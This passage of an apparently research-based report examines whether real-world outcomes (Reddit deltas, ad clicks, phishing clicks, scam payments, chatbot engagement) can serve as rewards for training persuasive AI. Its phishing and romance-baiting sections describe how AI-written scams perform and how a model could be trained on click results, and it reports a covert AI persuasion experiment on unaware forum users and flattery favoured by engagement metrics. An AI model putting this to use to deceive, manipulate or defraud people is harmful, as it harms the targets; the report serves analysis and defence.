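The shortage of new posts is a serious limit. To test whether a new version of a model raises the share of replies that earn a delta from 17% to 20%, a developer would need about 2,600 posts per version, based on the formula given earlier for comparing two versions, applied to a yes-or-no outcome. For *Can AI Change Your View?*, University of Zurich researchers replied to 1,061 posts in four months. At that pace the comparison would take about 20 months, so the forum can't provide feedback nearly as quickly as a unit test.

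A delta can also mark very different changes. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modified views and concessions, in which the poster grants a good point but keeps the original opinion. The poster who wrote about teachers' pay may have conceded only that the policy has a cost. Smaller changes may earn no delta.

A reply that earned no delta is harder to interpret than one that did, because the poster may have found it weak, never read it, or already changed their mind. When ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. This pattern also held among first-time challengers, so experienced users arriving early doesn't fully explain it.

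Matching replies by similarity can make this worse. If two people make the same point, the poster may reward only the first, and the dataset then records the second as a failed argument. The effect is probably modest, since entry order alone predicted the winner in only 54.3% of the training pairs.

The biggest weakness of these labels is their validity. The forum's users volunteer to have their views challenged, and under its rules they should be open to changing their minds. A model trained on what persuades them may do worse with people who never asked for an argument. Users also give deltas publicly, on a forum where changing one's mind is celebrated, so some deltas may reward effort or politeness. Deltas don't measure whether the change lasts, since nobody checks with the poster a month later.

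### Judging an argument persuasive

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety report published with that model, describes how the company used the forum to test its models. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then read each post with one reply, from a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations.

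OpenAI reported the results as a percentile, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly in the 80th to 90th percentile. OpenAI considered results well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

These evaluators were not the posters and didn't need to hold the opinion under attack, so they could give a 5 to an argument for something they already believed. Their scores are a different feedback signal from deltas, with advantages for training because they are graded and a developer can buy them for any new text within hours. But a model trained on them would learn to write what people consider persuasive, which may not change their minds.

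OpenAI seems to have stopped running the test. It doesn't appear in the *GPT-4.5 system card* from February 2025, which reports only two games between models. In one, a model posing as a con artist tries to get money from another model. In the other, a model tries to make another model say a secret word. OpenAI wrote that it was "reconsidering our approach", because real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, wide distribution and repeated exposure.

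Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. The framework covers only severe harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and OpenAI decided persuasion didn't fit its criteria. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the decision.

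Academic researchers still use the forum. *Detecting Winning Arguments* (2026), for example, describes a system that rates replies on separate persuasion strategies and uses the ratings to predict which reply won.

### A model trained on deltas

The Zurich researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas and tried it on real posters, in an experiment they hid from the forum's users. They randomly assigned each new post to this model or to one of two conditions with untuned models. In every condition, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another language model chose among them in a knockout tournament.

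| Source of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned models | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Untuned models with personal information about the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the untuned ones. If the groups were of similar size, the gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck. The untuned conditions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o, and those models may have written the better replies. The experiment gives no sign that training on deltas helped, but it doesn't prove that it did harm.

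The result makes sense given the method. The researchers wanted this model to match the community's style, so it learned to imitate people's comments, and people's replies usually fail to persuade. Some of the comments used for training had succeeded because they were posted early or answered an easily persuaded poster. The training data also included no unsuccessful comments, so the model couldn't learn what separates them from successful ones. Fine-tuning on successful conversations also added little in the *Levers* experiments, where selection by a reward model worked much better.

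Pairs of winning and losing replies would suit training a reward model, which would have been a natural judge for the knockout tournament. The researchers used a general language model instead. Chen and colleagues found only slight agreement between such models' judgments and posters' about which replies succeed, so a judge trained on deltas might have picked better replies.

Timing could also affect the comparison with ordinary users, because the system usually replied within about 15 minutes and early replies do better. The researchers report that their results held after they accounted for this. They also excluded more than half of the posts because the posts had later been deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high.

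Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, contrasts the 98th percentile that models reached in this forum experiment with the roughly 78th percentile that OpenAI's evaluators gave GPT-4o. Linch takes the gap as evidence that ordinary experiments don't elicit models' full persuasive ability.

The two percentiles measure different things, though. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich researchers compared the models' average success rate with individual users' averages. Averages vary much less than single replies, so the same advantage produces a far higher percentile.

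In the forum results, when a random reply from the untuned models is paired with one from an ordinary user, only the model's reply earns a delta in 16% of pairs and only the user's does in 2%. The remaining 81% or so are ties, nearly always because neither reply earns one. Counting each tie as half a win puts the models at only the 57th percentile. The gap between 78 and 98 is therefore almost no evidence of how well either test brought out the models' abilities.

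### Votes, likes and complaints

Reddit users can also vote any reply up or down, and the net vote is the reply's karma. Karma is finer-grained than a delta and comes from many more people. But *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) explains that karma reflects what the community endorses, and only a delta records that a reply changed someone's view. Readers can upvote a reply because they already agreed with it.

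Tan and colleagues mention debate sites such as CreateDebate and Debate.org as alternatives. None of them combines the forum's main advantages: the same person receives several attempts at persuasion, gives their own verdict on each argument, and has said they are willing to change their mind.

Likes on social media provide far more data. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author, posted close together and similar in meaning, that received very different numbers of likes. They found 1.57 million pairs, over 350 times as many as Tan and colleagues had. A large model then wrote explanations of why one tweet had done better, and the researchers trained a small model on these explanations. The small model surpassed GPT-4 on their measures of persuasiveness. Comparing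 tweets by the same author removes most of the effect of fame, but likes, as with upvotes, may come from people who already agreed.

Consumer complaints have a more concrete outcome. The same paper describes a study by Shin and Kim (2023) of more than 780,000 complaints, in which those written by a model got a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for those written by people. The study was observational, so the people who used a chatbot may simply have had stronger cases. Even so, a favourable outcome requires the persuadee to do more than register a reaction, which is all a delta or a like requires.

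## What do advertising clicks and purchases teach a model?

Online advertising platforms record whether each person who sees an advertisement clicks on it. This feedback signal arrives within moments and comes from people who aren't trying to please a researcher. The click-through rate is the share of views that lead to a click, and the conversion rate is the share that lead to an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. Advertising companies now use both rates to train the models that write their advertisements.

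Meta's paper *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model with 7 billion parameters that helps businesses word their Facebook ads. An advertiser enters a text, AdLlama suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which ones to run.

### How old tests became a reward

Before Meta offered AI suggestions, advertisers could write several texts for one advertisement. Facebook showed the texts to users and recorded the clicks on each. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so Jiang and colleagues attribute any difference in clicks to the text. They formed about 7 million pairs from English texts with at least 2,000 views each. For example, if 3.3% of viewers clicked on a bookshop's "Find your next novel" and 3.0% clicked on its "New books every Friday", the first text would win the pair.

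The reward model gives each text a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first text wins:

$$P(\text{text 1 beats text 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the texts that won. Because only differences in score count, the model doesn't have to learn whether people click more on advertisements for restaurants than on those for insurance. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the click-through rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

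The pairs are a less controlled comparison than a proper A/B test. Facebook's tool looks for the best-performing text while the advertisement is running, so it may not show every text to the same kind of people. If one text was shown to people who were already more interested, the reward model would score its wording too highly.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (the PPO method mentioned earlier) trained AdLlama to rewrite advertisements in ways that maximise the average of

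$$r(x, y) - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) - \alpha \, \text{length}(y)$$

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is AdLlama's version. The first term is the reward model's score, and the second is the drift penalty described earlier. The third penalises length, because AdLlama otherwise tended to write longer and longer texts. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the texts started to become repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore used a small set of human judgments and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version of the model.

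All the rewards came from stored data. The reward model learned from texts that people had written, and AdLlama trained on that model's predictions, with no data on clicks for its own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest a live loop as a next step, in which Facebook would show the new texts, record the clicks, update both models and repeat.

### What the ten-week test found

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The advertisers created about 640,000 text variations. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.0296).

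The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the rates are 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

The test also measures the effect of offering advertisers a tool, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the texts it writes. Advertisers could ignore or edit the suggestions, so the gain for advertisements that used AdLlama's wording may be larger than 6.7%. But advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, and Facebook favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from.

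The test also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the click data. The imitation model learned from curated examples and never used the 7 million pairs, so the 6.7% reflects both.

### How a reward model that is right 57% of the time can help

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen, when guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy is low partly because the recorded winners are unreliable. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate has only 60 clicks, so the typical error in its rate is about 13% of the rate. If the true rates of different texts for the same advertisement have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, even a perfect judge would agree with the recorded winner in only 71% of pairs with the minimum number of views.

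In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba measured how this noise affects training. They trained models on pairs of product titles and tested every model on the same reliable pairs. Accuracy was 52.3% after training on products with up to 100 views, 54.9% with 100 to 500 views, and 57.6% with more than 500.

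A weak judge can still help by choosing among many texts, as with simulated listeners. If scores and click-through rates follow bell curves, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. By the earlier formula for best-of-k selection, the top-scoring text out of 12 would beat an average one by 0.36 standard deviations, and the top one out of 100 by 0.55. With the 10% standard deviation assumed above, those are gains of 3.6% and 5.5% in clicks. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts the model's usual output, so it could plausibly raise clicks by several percent.

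### Clicks or purchases?

Most advertisers care more about sales than clicks, but sales are much rarer. If p is the rate of the outcome and g is the relative gain a developer wants to detect, each version needs about

$$n \approx 15.7 \times \frac{1-p}{p \, g^2}$$

views. This is the earlier formula for comparing two versions, applied to a yes-or-no outcome. With a click-through rate of 1%, detecting a gain of 6.7% takes about 350,000 views per group. With a purchase rate of 0.05%, it takes about 7 million. Either way, each group needs about 3,500 clicks or purchases, but the purchases take twenty times as many views to collect. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, and say they used clicks because purchases are so sparse that the conversion rate is far noisier.

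Real tests need more views than this because the formula treats every view as independent, but views of the same advertiser's ads tend to have similar results. In Meta's test, the standard error that most fully accounted for this similarity was about four times as large as a simpler model's. Offsetting that increase would take about 16 times as many views.

*Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026) reports three-week experiments in which each group produced more than 100 billion views. At that pace, a large platform can collect 7 million views per group in about two minutes.

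Smaller experiments are less able to detect differences in click-through rate. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) ran advertisements on the social network X for 20 days and got 7,546 clicks from 4.9 million views, a rate of 0.15%. They found no overall difference between advertisements made by human-AI teams and those made by all-human teams. But at that rate, detecting a gain the size of AdLlama's would take about 2.3 million views in each of the two groups, nearly the whole experiment, even if all views were independent. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

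Developers can also train on predicted purchases. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for search advertisements at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained one predictor to estimate both the chance of a click and the chance of a click followed by a conversion. The two estimates share most of a network, so the plentiful click data can help it learn about the rare conversions. A language model trained with these predictions as feedback raised the share of views that ended in a conversion by 9.19% compared with Baidu's older system, while a model trained by imitation raised it by 5.25%.

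Most of the predicted gain in conversions disappeared when training also rewarded variety and quality. After training for correct length and format alone, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128%. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450%, but the texts became more repetitive, and their quality score, which covers relevance, correctness and compliance, fell from 0.88 to 0.66. With further rewards for variety and quality, the final system's predicted rate was 0.203%. The predictor had apparently given high scores to many texts that Baidu wouldn't want to publish, and these figures don't show whether real customers would have bought more after seeing those texts.

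### Choosing an advertisement and improving its writer

For decades, advertisers have used A/B tests to choose between finished advertisements. Each test shows which of two texts works better for one product, and the result may be useless for the next. Training uses many such results to change the model that writes the texts, so the lessons can carry over to products whose advertisements have never been tested.

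This matters most to small businesses. Suppose a shop's advertisement gets 20,000 views a month and 1% of viewers click. Finding out which of two texts is 6.7% better would take 700,000 views, or almost three years. A model trained on other advertisers' tests can offer the shop a better text on the first day.

Luck can also decide which text wins, as in the elimination contests described earlier. If one human title competes with ten AI titles that are just as good, an AI title will finish first 91% of the time. Chen, Ren and colleagues dealt with this by running two copies of their test in parallel. A pair got full weight in training only if the same title won in both, and half weight otherwise.

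Judging advertisements and improving them also seem to be different skills. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini which of two images of the same product had the higher click-through rate. It chose correctly about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet when Gemini suggested changes to existing images on the shopping site JD.com, clicks rose by 5.52%. Perhaps an untidy layout is easy to fix, while two professional images may differ only in ways that are hard to judge.

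### Titles, images and videos

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested AI-written titles for a million products against human-written ones. Titles from a model that had only been given instructions got 9.83% fewer clicks than the human titles. After the model was trained to imitate successful AI titles, its titles got 0.92% more clicks. Preference optimisation, which also used the losing titles, raised the gain to 3.48%, and weighting the pairs by reliability and size of gain raised it to 4.76%. When Alibaba used the system for all its traffic, the gain was 1.11%, which is a better guide to the system's everyday value.

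*CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan video advertisements for JD.com, using data from about 70,000 products. The untrained model's videos had a click-through rate of 1.12%. Training it to imitate plans from the most-clicked fifth of advertisements raised the rate to 1.76%, and reinforcement learning against a click predictor raised it to 2.05%. The full system, which also reviewed its own videos and kept a record of past mistakes, reached 2.21%.

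These experiments make it possible to estimate what training on outcomes adds to imitation.

| Company | Advertisement | Outcome | Relative gain over the imitating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Jiang and colleagues) | Facebook text | Clicks | 6.7% |
| Alibaba (Chen, Ren and colleagues) | Product titles | Clicks | 3.8% |
| Baidu (Wang and colleagues) | Search text | Conversions | 3.7% |
| JD.com (Huang and colleagues) | Video plans | Clicks | 16% |

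The three gains for text are similar, although the last three imitating models had an advantage over Meta's because their developers had already used clicks to choose the examples. The video result is less certain because the test covered only 430 products. Only Meta reported margins of error for its main results, and every company tested its own system on its own platform.

Clicks have been harder to learn from when the ads are images. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a reward model for JD.com that picked the more-clicked image in 58.6% of pairs. When they trained an image-generation system on its scores alone, the share of images whose background suited the product fell from 84% to 60%. With an extra training objective, the share fell only to 80%, and adding the resulting images to the site raised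 clicks by 2% in a test with over 60 million views.

Zhang and colleagues trained their model on real clicks, without a reward model. They put edited images on the site and used the clicks to form 68,704 pairs for preference optimisation. This is closer to a live feedback loop than AdLlama's training, since the model learned from reactions to its own suggestions. Standard preference optimisation raised clicks by only 0.68% over the original images, while a version that also taught the model to ignore the order of its suggestions raised them by 6.86%.

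That is only slightly better than the 5.52% from Gemini, which had no click training. If the click-through rate was around 1%, confirming the difference would take about 10 million views for each system, but the whole experiment had about 20 million views split among at least seven systems. A strong general model may provide most of the benefit without click data, although click training brought a model with 8 billion parameters up to Gemini's level here.

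The academic study *AI in Disguise* also compared AI and human advertisements on a commercial platform. It covered more than 300,000 advertisements on the network Taboola, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*. The AI advertisements had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human ones. But MediaPost reports that the two performed about equally under the tightest statistical controls. The researchers compared advertisements from the same advertiser, campaign and day, so the raw gap probably reflects which advertisers chose to use AI. Taboola commissioned the research, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026). The study tested AI advertisements in general, so it doesn't show the effect of training on clicks.

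### What a click shows about belief

A click shows that someone wanted to see more or clicked by accident. It doesn't show whether they believed the advertisement or already wanted the product. The absence of a click shows even less, because most people who scroll past an advertisement have barely read it, and a few may remember it and later buy the product in a shop.

Ranking texts by clicks can also give a different result from ranking them by purchases. Suppose 2% of viewers click on "Free books this weekend", but only 1% of those buy anything once they learn that the offer requires a subscription. Another text, "20% off all novels", gets clicks from 1% of viewers, and 5% of them buy. The second text gets half as many clicks but leads to two and a half times as many purchases. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks but not purchases, so their conclusion that AdLlama improves advertisers'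 return on investment rests on the assumption that the extra clicks are worth as much as the others.

The ads people say they prefer may not be the ones they click. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that participants preferred AI-written advertisements to human ones 59.1% of the time, but it is a survey result. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, people liked the videos from an older system called AutoCut least, yet AutoCut had the highest click-through rate of the systems compared with the new one, so a model trained on stated preferences would have learned to avoid videos that drew clicks.

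The click-through rate is also an average over everyone who sees the advertisement. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026) points out that training on this average ignores large differences in taste between groups of users. A text that appeals to most viewers can get the highest rate even if it puts off a minority whom another text would have persuaded.

A purchase is better evidence of persuasion than a click because it costs the buyer money, but the buyer may have planned it anyway. To count the purchases an advertisement causes, a company has to compare people who see it with similar people who don't. A test of two texts shows only which one sells more. Neither kind of test measures what people believe. With brand advertisements, a company tries to change how people see it without asking them to do anything, so clicks are a particularly poor measure. Jiang and colleagues left brand advertisements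 out of their analysis.

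## Are phishing clicks and scam payments a checkable reward?

Social engineering looks much easier to check than a change of mind, because a fraudster can see whether a password works or money arrives. The fraudster can also usually attribute that result to the attack, since hardly anyone types a password into a stranger's website or sends a stranger money unprompted. By contrast, an advertiser who counts purchases still has to work out how many customers would have bought the product anyway.

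Most of the research is about phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender, usually by email, to get people to open a malicious link or reveal information. Spear phishing is tailored to the recipient.

### From the inbox to the loss

A phishing email earns nothing until it has got through a chain of steps. It has to reach the inbox, the recipient has to click the link and enter something like a password, and the attacker has to turn that into money before anyone stops them. The chance of a loss is therefore a product:

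$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{delivered}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{delivered}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{click}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{data})$$

Each step is rarer than the one before because it requires all the earlier ones. It also comes later and is closer to what the attacker wants.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured several of these steps at a large American university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails that appeared to come from inside the university. The security team sent one of the six to each of 9,129 employees as part of its regular phishing drills. The system recorded whether people entered data, but not what they typed.

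| Topic of the email | Opened | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 62% | 21.5% | 10.9% | 50% |
| Upcoming event | 38% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 39% |
| Job offer | 51% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 23% |
| All | 50% | 11.5% | 5.1% | 44% |

Opens, the earliest signal, were misleading, since more people opened the job offer than the event email but only a third as many entered data. Clicks ranked the three topics in the same order as data entry but understated the differences. The supervisor's request got less than five times as many clicks as the job offer, but about ten times as many people entered data.

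Phishing drills don't take anyone's money, so these studies can't measure how often a click leads to a payment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) needed that rate to estimate the profitability of AI phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They found no credible figure, so they used conversion rates from ordinary marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. Earlier research cited by Bethany and colleagues found that at least 7.42% of visitors to real phishing sites gave up their credentials and then suffered fraudulent transactions. That is near the top of the marketing range but far below the 44% of clickers who entered data in the drill.

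### How often people click

Heiding and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on AI phishing. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. Ordinary spam, edited to get past filters, got clicks from 12% of its recipients. The click rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that people could correct. The AI emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about four cents each. Doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per person.

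The AI clearly beat the spam, but with about 25 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that it matched the experts. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI and the experts runs from about −28 to +28 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI wrote a different email for each person and the experts wrote one for their whole group.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university, who had received a general warning that a drill was coming. The table compares click rates in the three experiments.

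| Experiment | People | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | 54% | 54% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 employees | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | 3,410 employees | 10% | 24% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 4,331 employees | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Most of the gap between 54% and 10% probably comes from the recipients. Volunteers who agreed to receive marketing emails are more likely to click than employees just warned about phishing. Human experts' results also vary between studies. In a 2023 experiment with 112 participants, emails by people using psychological techniques reached 79% and GPT-4's reached 44%, according to Czybik and colleagues. Human experts presumably didn't get worse at phishing before 2024, so comparing AI's results across these years doesn't show how fast it improved.

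In the German study, the researchers randomly assigned employees with information online to receive either a personalised AI email or a generic one. The personalised emails were about 1.8 times as effective, with 10.4% of recipients clicking compared with 5.9% for the generic ones. The two types of email also covered different topics, so some of that difference may not come from the personal details. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from a research institute behind the study, calls the personalised emails three times as effective. That figure overstates the effect of personalisation because the researchers could write personalised emails only to people with information online, while most of the people who got generic emails had none.

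The human advantage in personalised emails is statistically clear, but it is based on 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, all written by one senior security researcher. The team generated the AI emails on its own computers, using open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Czybik and colleagues regard their AI click rates as a lower bound, partly because ChatGPT produced better profiles of people in a small trial.

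None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a model with 14 billion parameters. AI phishing already worked with these older or smaller models, and current ones may achieve higher rates than those reported here.

Surveys are a cheaper source of feedback. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails written by GPT-4o and asked what they would do. Across 1,436 ratings, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% with each of three additions of workplace detail. In a smaller pilot, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 25 people said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's text messages and 21% of those written by students, though the difference is uncertain.

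These answers may not predict behavior well, since the participants knew they were judging phishing. In the German field experiment, people with the most information online were about half as likely as others to click on personalised emails. This doesn't strictly conflict with the survey, which varied the detail for each person, while the field experiment compared different people. But a developer couldn't assume that emails that do better in a survey would also do better in an inbox.

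### Measuring success without training on it

All these studies measured how well phishing works, but none trained a model on the results. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported that its researchers were working on using results to improve the model. Heiding and colleagues' 2024 tool could in principle learn from its successes and failures, but they did not try to fine-tune a model. The journal version of the 2024 study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 participants and click rates.

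Czybik and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented profiles and emails from GPT-4o to make its output better structured, before they had any clicks to train on. They also cite a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski that tested fine-tuned models on 23,743 recipients, but they don't say in their summary what those models were trained on.

Training a model on phishing clicks would not require unusual techniques. Meta's AdLlama learned from advertising clicks, and a server records a click on a phishing link in the same way. But the three field experiments recorded only about 1,600 clicks in total, while Meta had 7 million pairs of texts. Criminals may have more data than researchers and have no reason to publish what they do with it, so the absence of such training from these studies is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

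### What makes the signal unreliable

A click is fairly good evidence that an email worked, but a missing click is hard to interpret. Of the 101 people in the 2024 experiment, 57 didn't click, and 41 of those showed no other activity, such as claiming their gift card. Many of the 41 may never have read the email, but a reward based on clicks would count all of them as failures of the writing.

Spam filters cause a similar problem. Over 60 days, the American university's defences caught 18,693 phishing attempts and let 934 through, or about 5%. If 5% of emails arrived and 5% of their recipients entered data, only about one email in 400 would yield data, and the filter would cause most of the failures. Both large field experiments let their emails bypass the filters, so their click rates don't account for filtering.

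Filters vary a lot in how much they catch. The German university's commercial filter flagged 1 of Czybik and colleagues' 3,949 emails. Language models seem to do better. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, although a sample of 18 can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 15%. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), generative models recognised 927 of 1,026 scam samples, or 90%.

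Many security products open the links in incoming mail to check them, and the sender's log may record this as a click. If four recipients in a hundred click and a scanner opens the links sent to three others, the log shows a click rate of 7% instead of 4%. This wouldn't affect a comparison between emails if scanners checked them all equally often, but if they checked suspicious emails more often, a model trained on the raw log could raise its score by writing emails that look suspicious. Data entry is a better signal because a scanner doesn't usually type in a password.

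People also click for reasons other than being deceived. Some may be curious or want to investigate. In the German experiment, the few people who answered a survey after clicking tended to agree that they had suspected something was wrong.

Attackers can also lose access before the later results arrive, because email providers close accounts and browsers block malicious sites. According to research that Bethany and colleagues cite, the average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours, and a small share of campaigns accounts for most victims. An attacker's results would therefore depend heavily on which few campaigns happened to succeed.

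Long scams give the slowest signal. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an emotional relationship with someone before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people each talked with a human operator and an AI, believing that both were human. About ten people (46%) did what the AI asked, and about four (18%) did what the human asked. They also trusted the AI more (p = .007). *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that the conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues.

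A payment at the end of such a scam would be close to what the scammer wants, but it is only one yes-or-no signal for a week of messages. Survey ratings have the same credit assignment problem, over much shorter conversations. The experiment measured only whether people complied with a request, so it doesn't show how many would have lost money.

Finally, people and organisations can learn from attacks, whereas a unit test's result doesn't depend on how often a program has failed it. At the German university, two drills in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a later email closely modelled on them had a rate of 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that employees had become more aware, though holidays and unused accounts may also explain the drop, and research on awareness training has had mixed results. If people do learn, past clicks become less useful for predicting what will deceive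 them.

### Drills as a source of data for defenders

Employers' phishing drills are the main lawful source of real clicks. Employees usually can't opt out, which raises questions about consent, but nothing is stolen, and those who fall for an email are taught to recognise the next one. The German team had approval from the data protection offices and the staff council, kept the clicks anonymous and didn't release its code.

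Drills can produce a lot of data. If the American university sent each employee one email a month, it would record about 110,000 outcomes a year, nearly twice the number of conversations behind the *Levers* reward model. But many of those outcomes would come from the same few emails. The 9,129 results in Bethany and colleagues' study cover only six emails, too few to show in general what makes a phishing email work or whether GPT-4 writes better ones than people do.

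The size of the workforce also limits which steps a drill can compare. At the click rate in that study, finding out whether one email gets 20% more clicks than another takes about 3,000 recipients per email. Detecting the same relative increase in data entry takes about 7,300 per email, so comparing two emails would need more people than the university employs.

For defenders, the most useful outcome to measure may be how often people report an email, which an attacker would never want to increase. The American university also records who reports an email, because a single report can warn the security team about a message that thousands of others have received. In *Engineered Persuasion*, as the emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click became less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it, a change that click rates don't measure.

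## Does training on engagement or approval produce changed beliefs?

Companies that run chatbots can record how long people talk, whether they come back and which replies they like. They can collect millions of these signals at almost no cost, but none of the signals measures whether anyone's beliefs changed. A company that trains on them is optimising a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the quantity that matters.

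Attention, clicks, approval, stated attitudes and actions are different quantities, and raising one needn't raise the next. Suppose a campaign for the congestion charge tests three versions of a chatbot on people like Maria, with these invented results:

| Version | Average conversation | Thumbs-up | Rise in stated support | Sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user and agrees with their complaints | 14 minutes | 60% | 1 pp | 2% |
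| Gives facts about traffic and air | 9 minutes | 45% | 9 pp | 4% |
| Asks for a signature and explains how to give it | 5 minutes | 35% | 4 pp | 8% |

If the campaign picks a version based on time spent or thumbs-up ratings, it will choose the flattering one, which changes the fewest minds and collects the fewest signatures. It will choose the factual version if it uses stated support instead, but that version collects half as many signatures as the practical one.

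How much a proxy helps depends on its correlation with the target. Under the earlier formula for best-of-k selection, using a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 to choose the best of 12 replies gains about 0.8 standard deviations on the target. If the correlation is −0.2, the chosen reply will on average be worse than a random one.

Training can also weaken a correlation between conversation length and persuasion that existed before training. People who are starting to accept an argument probably talk for longer, but a model rewarded for long conversations can learn to keep people talking with teasing questions instead of persuading them.

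### Agreeing with a petition and signing it

The best direct evidence on attitudes and actions comes from two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A model then tried to persuade some of them to sign, in conversations that averaged about seven minutes, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website, agreed to receive emails and submitted the form.

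The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and five models. Some prompts told the model to give information about the petition or the organisation behind it, and others came from a varied pool of 200. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points, and the share who left a donation with the petition's organisation instead of switching it to another charity by 11.3 points. When people could give away part of their own bonus, they gave only 8p more.

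The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6. It compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in the control group. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points on average.

Support for the petitions also rose, so attitudes and actions moved in the same direction overall. But the approaches that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

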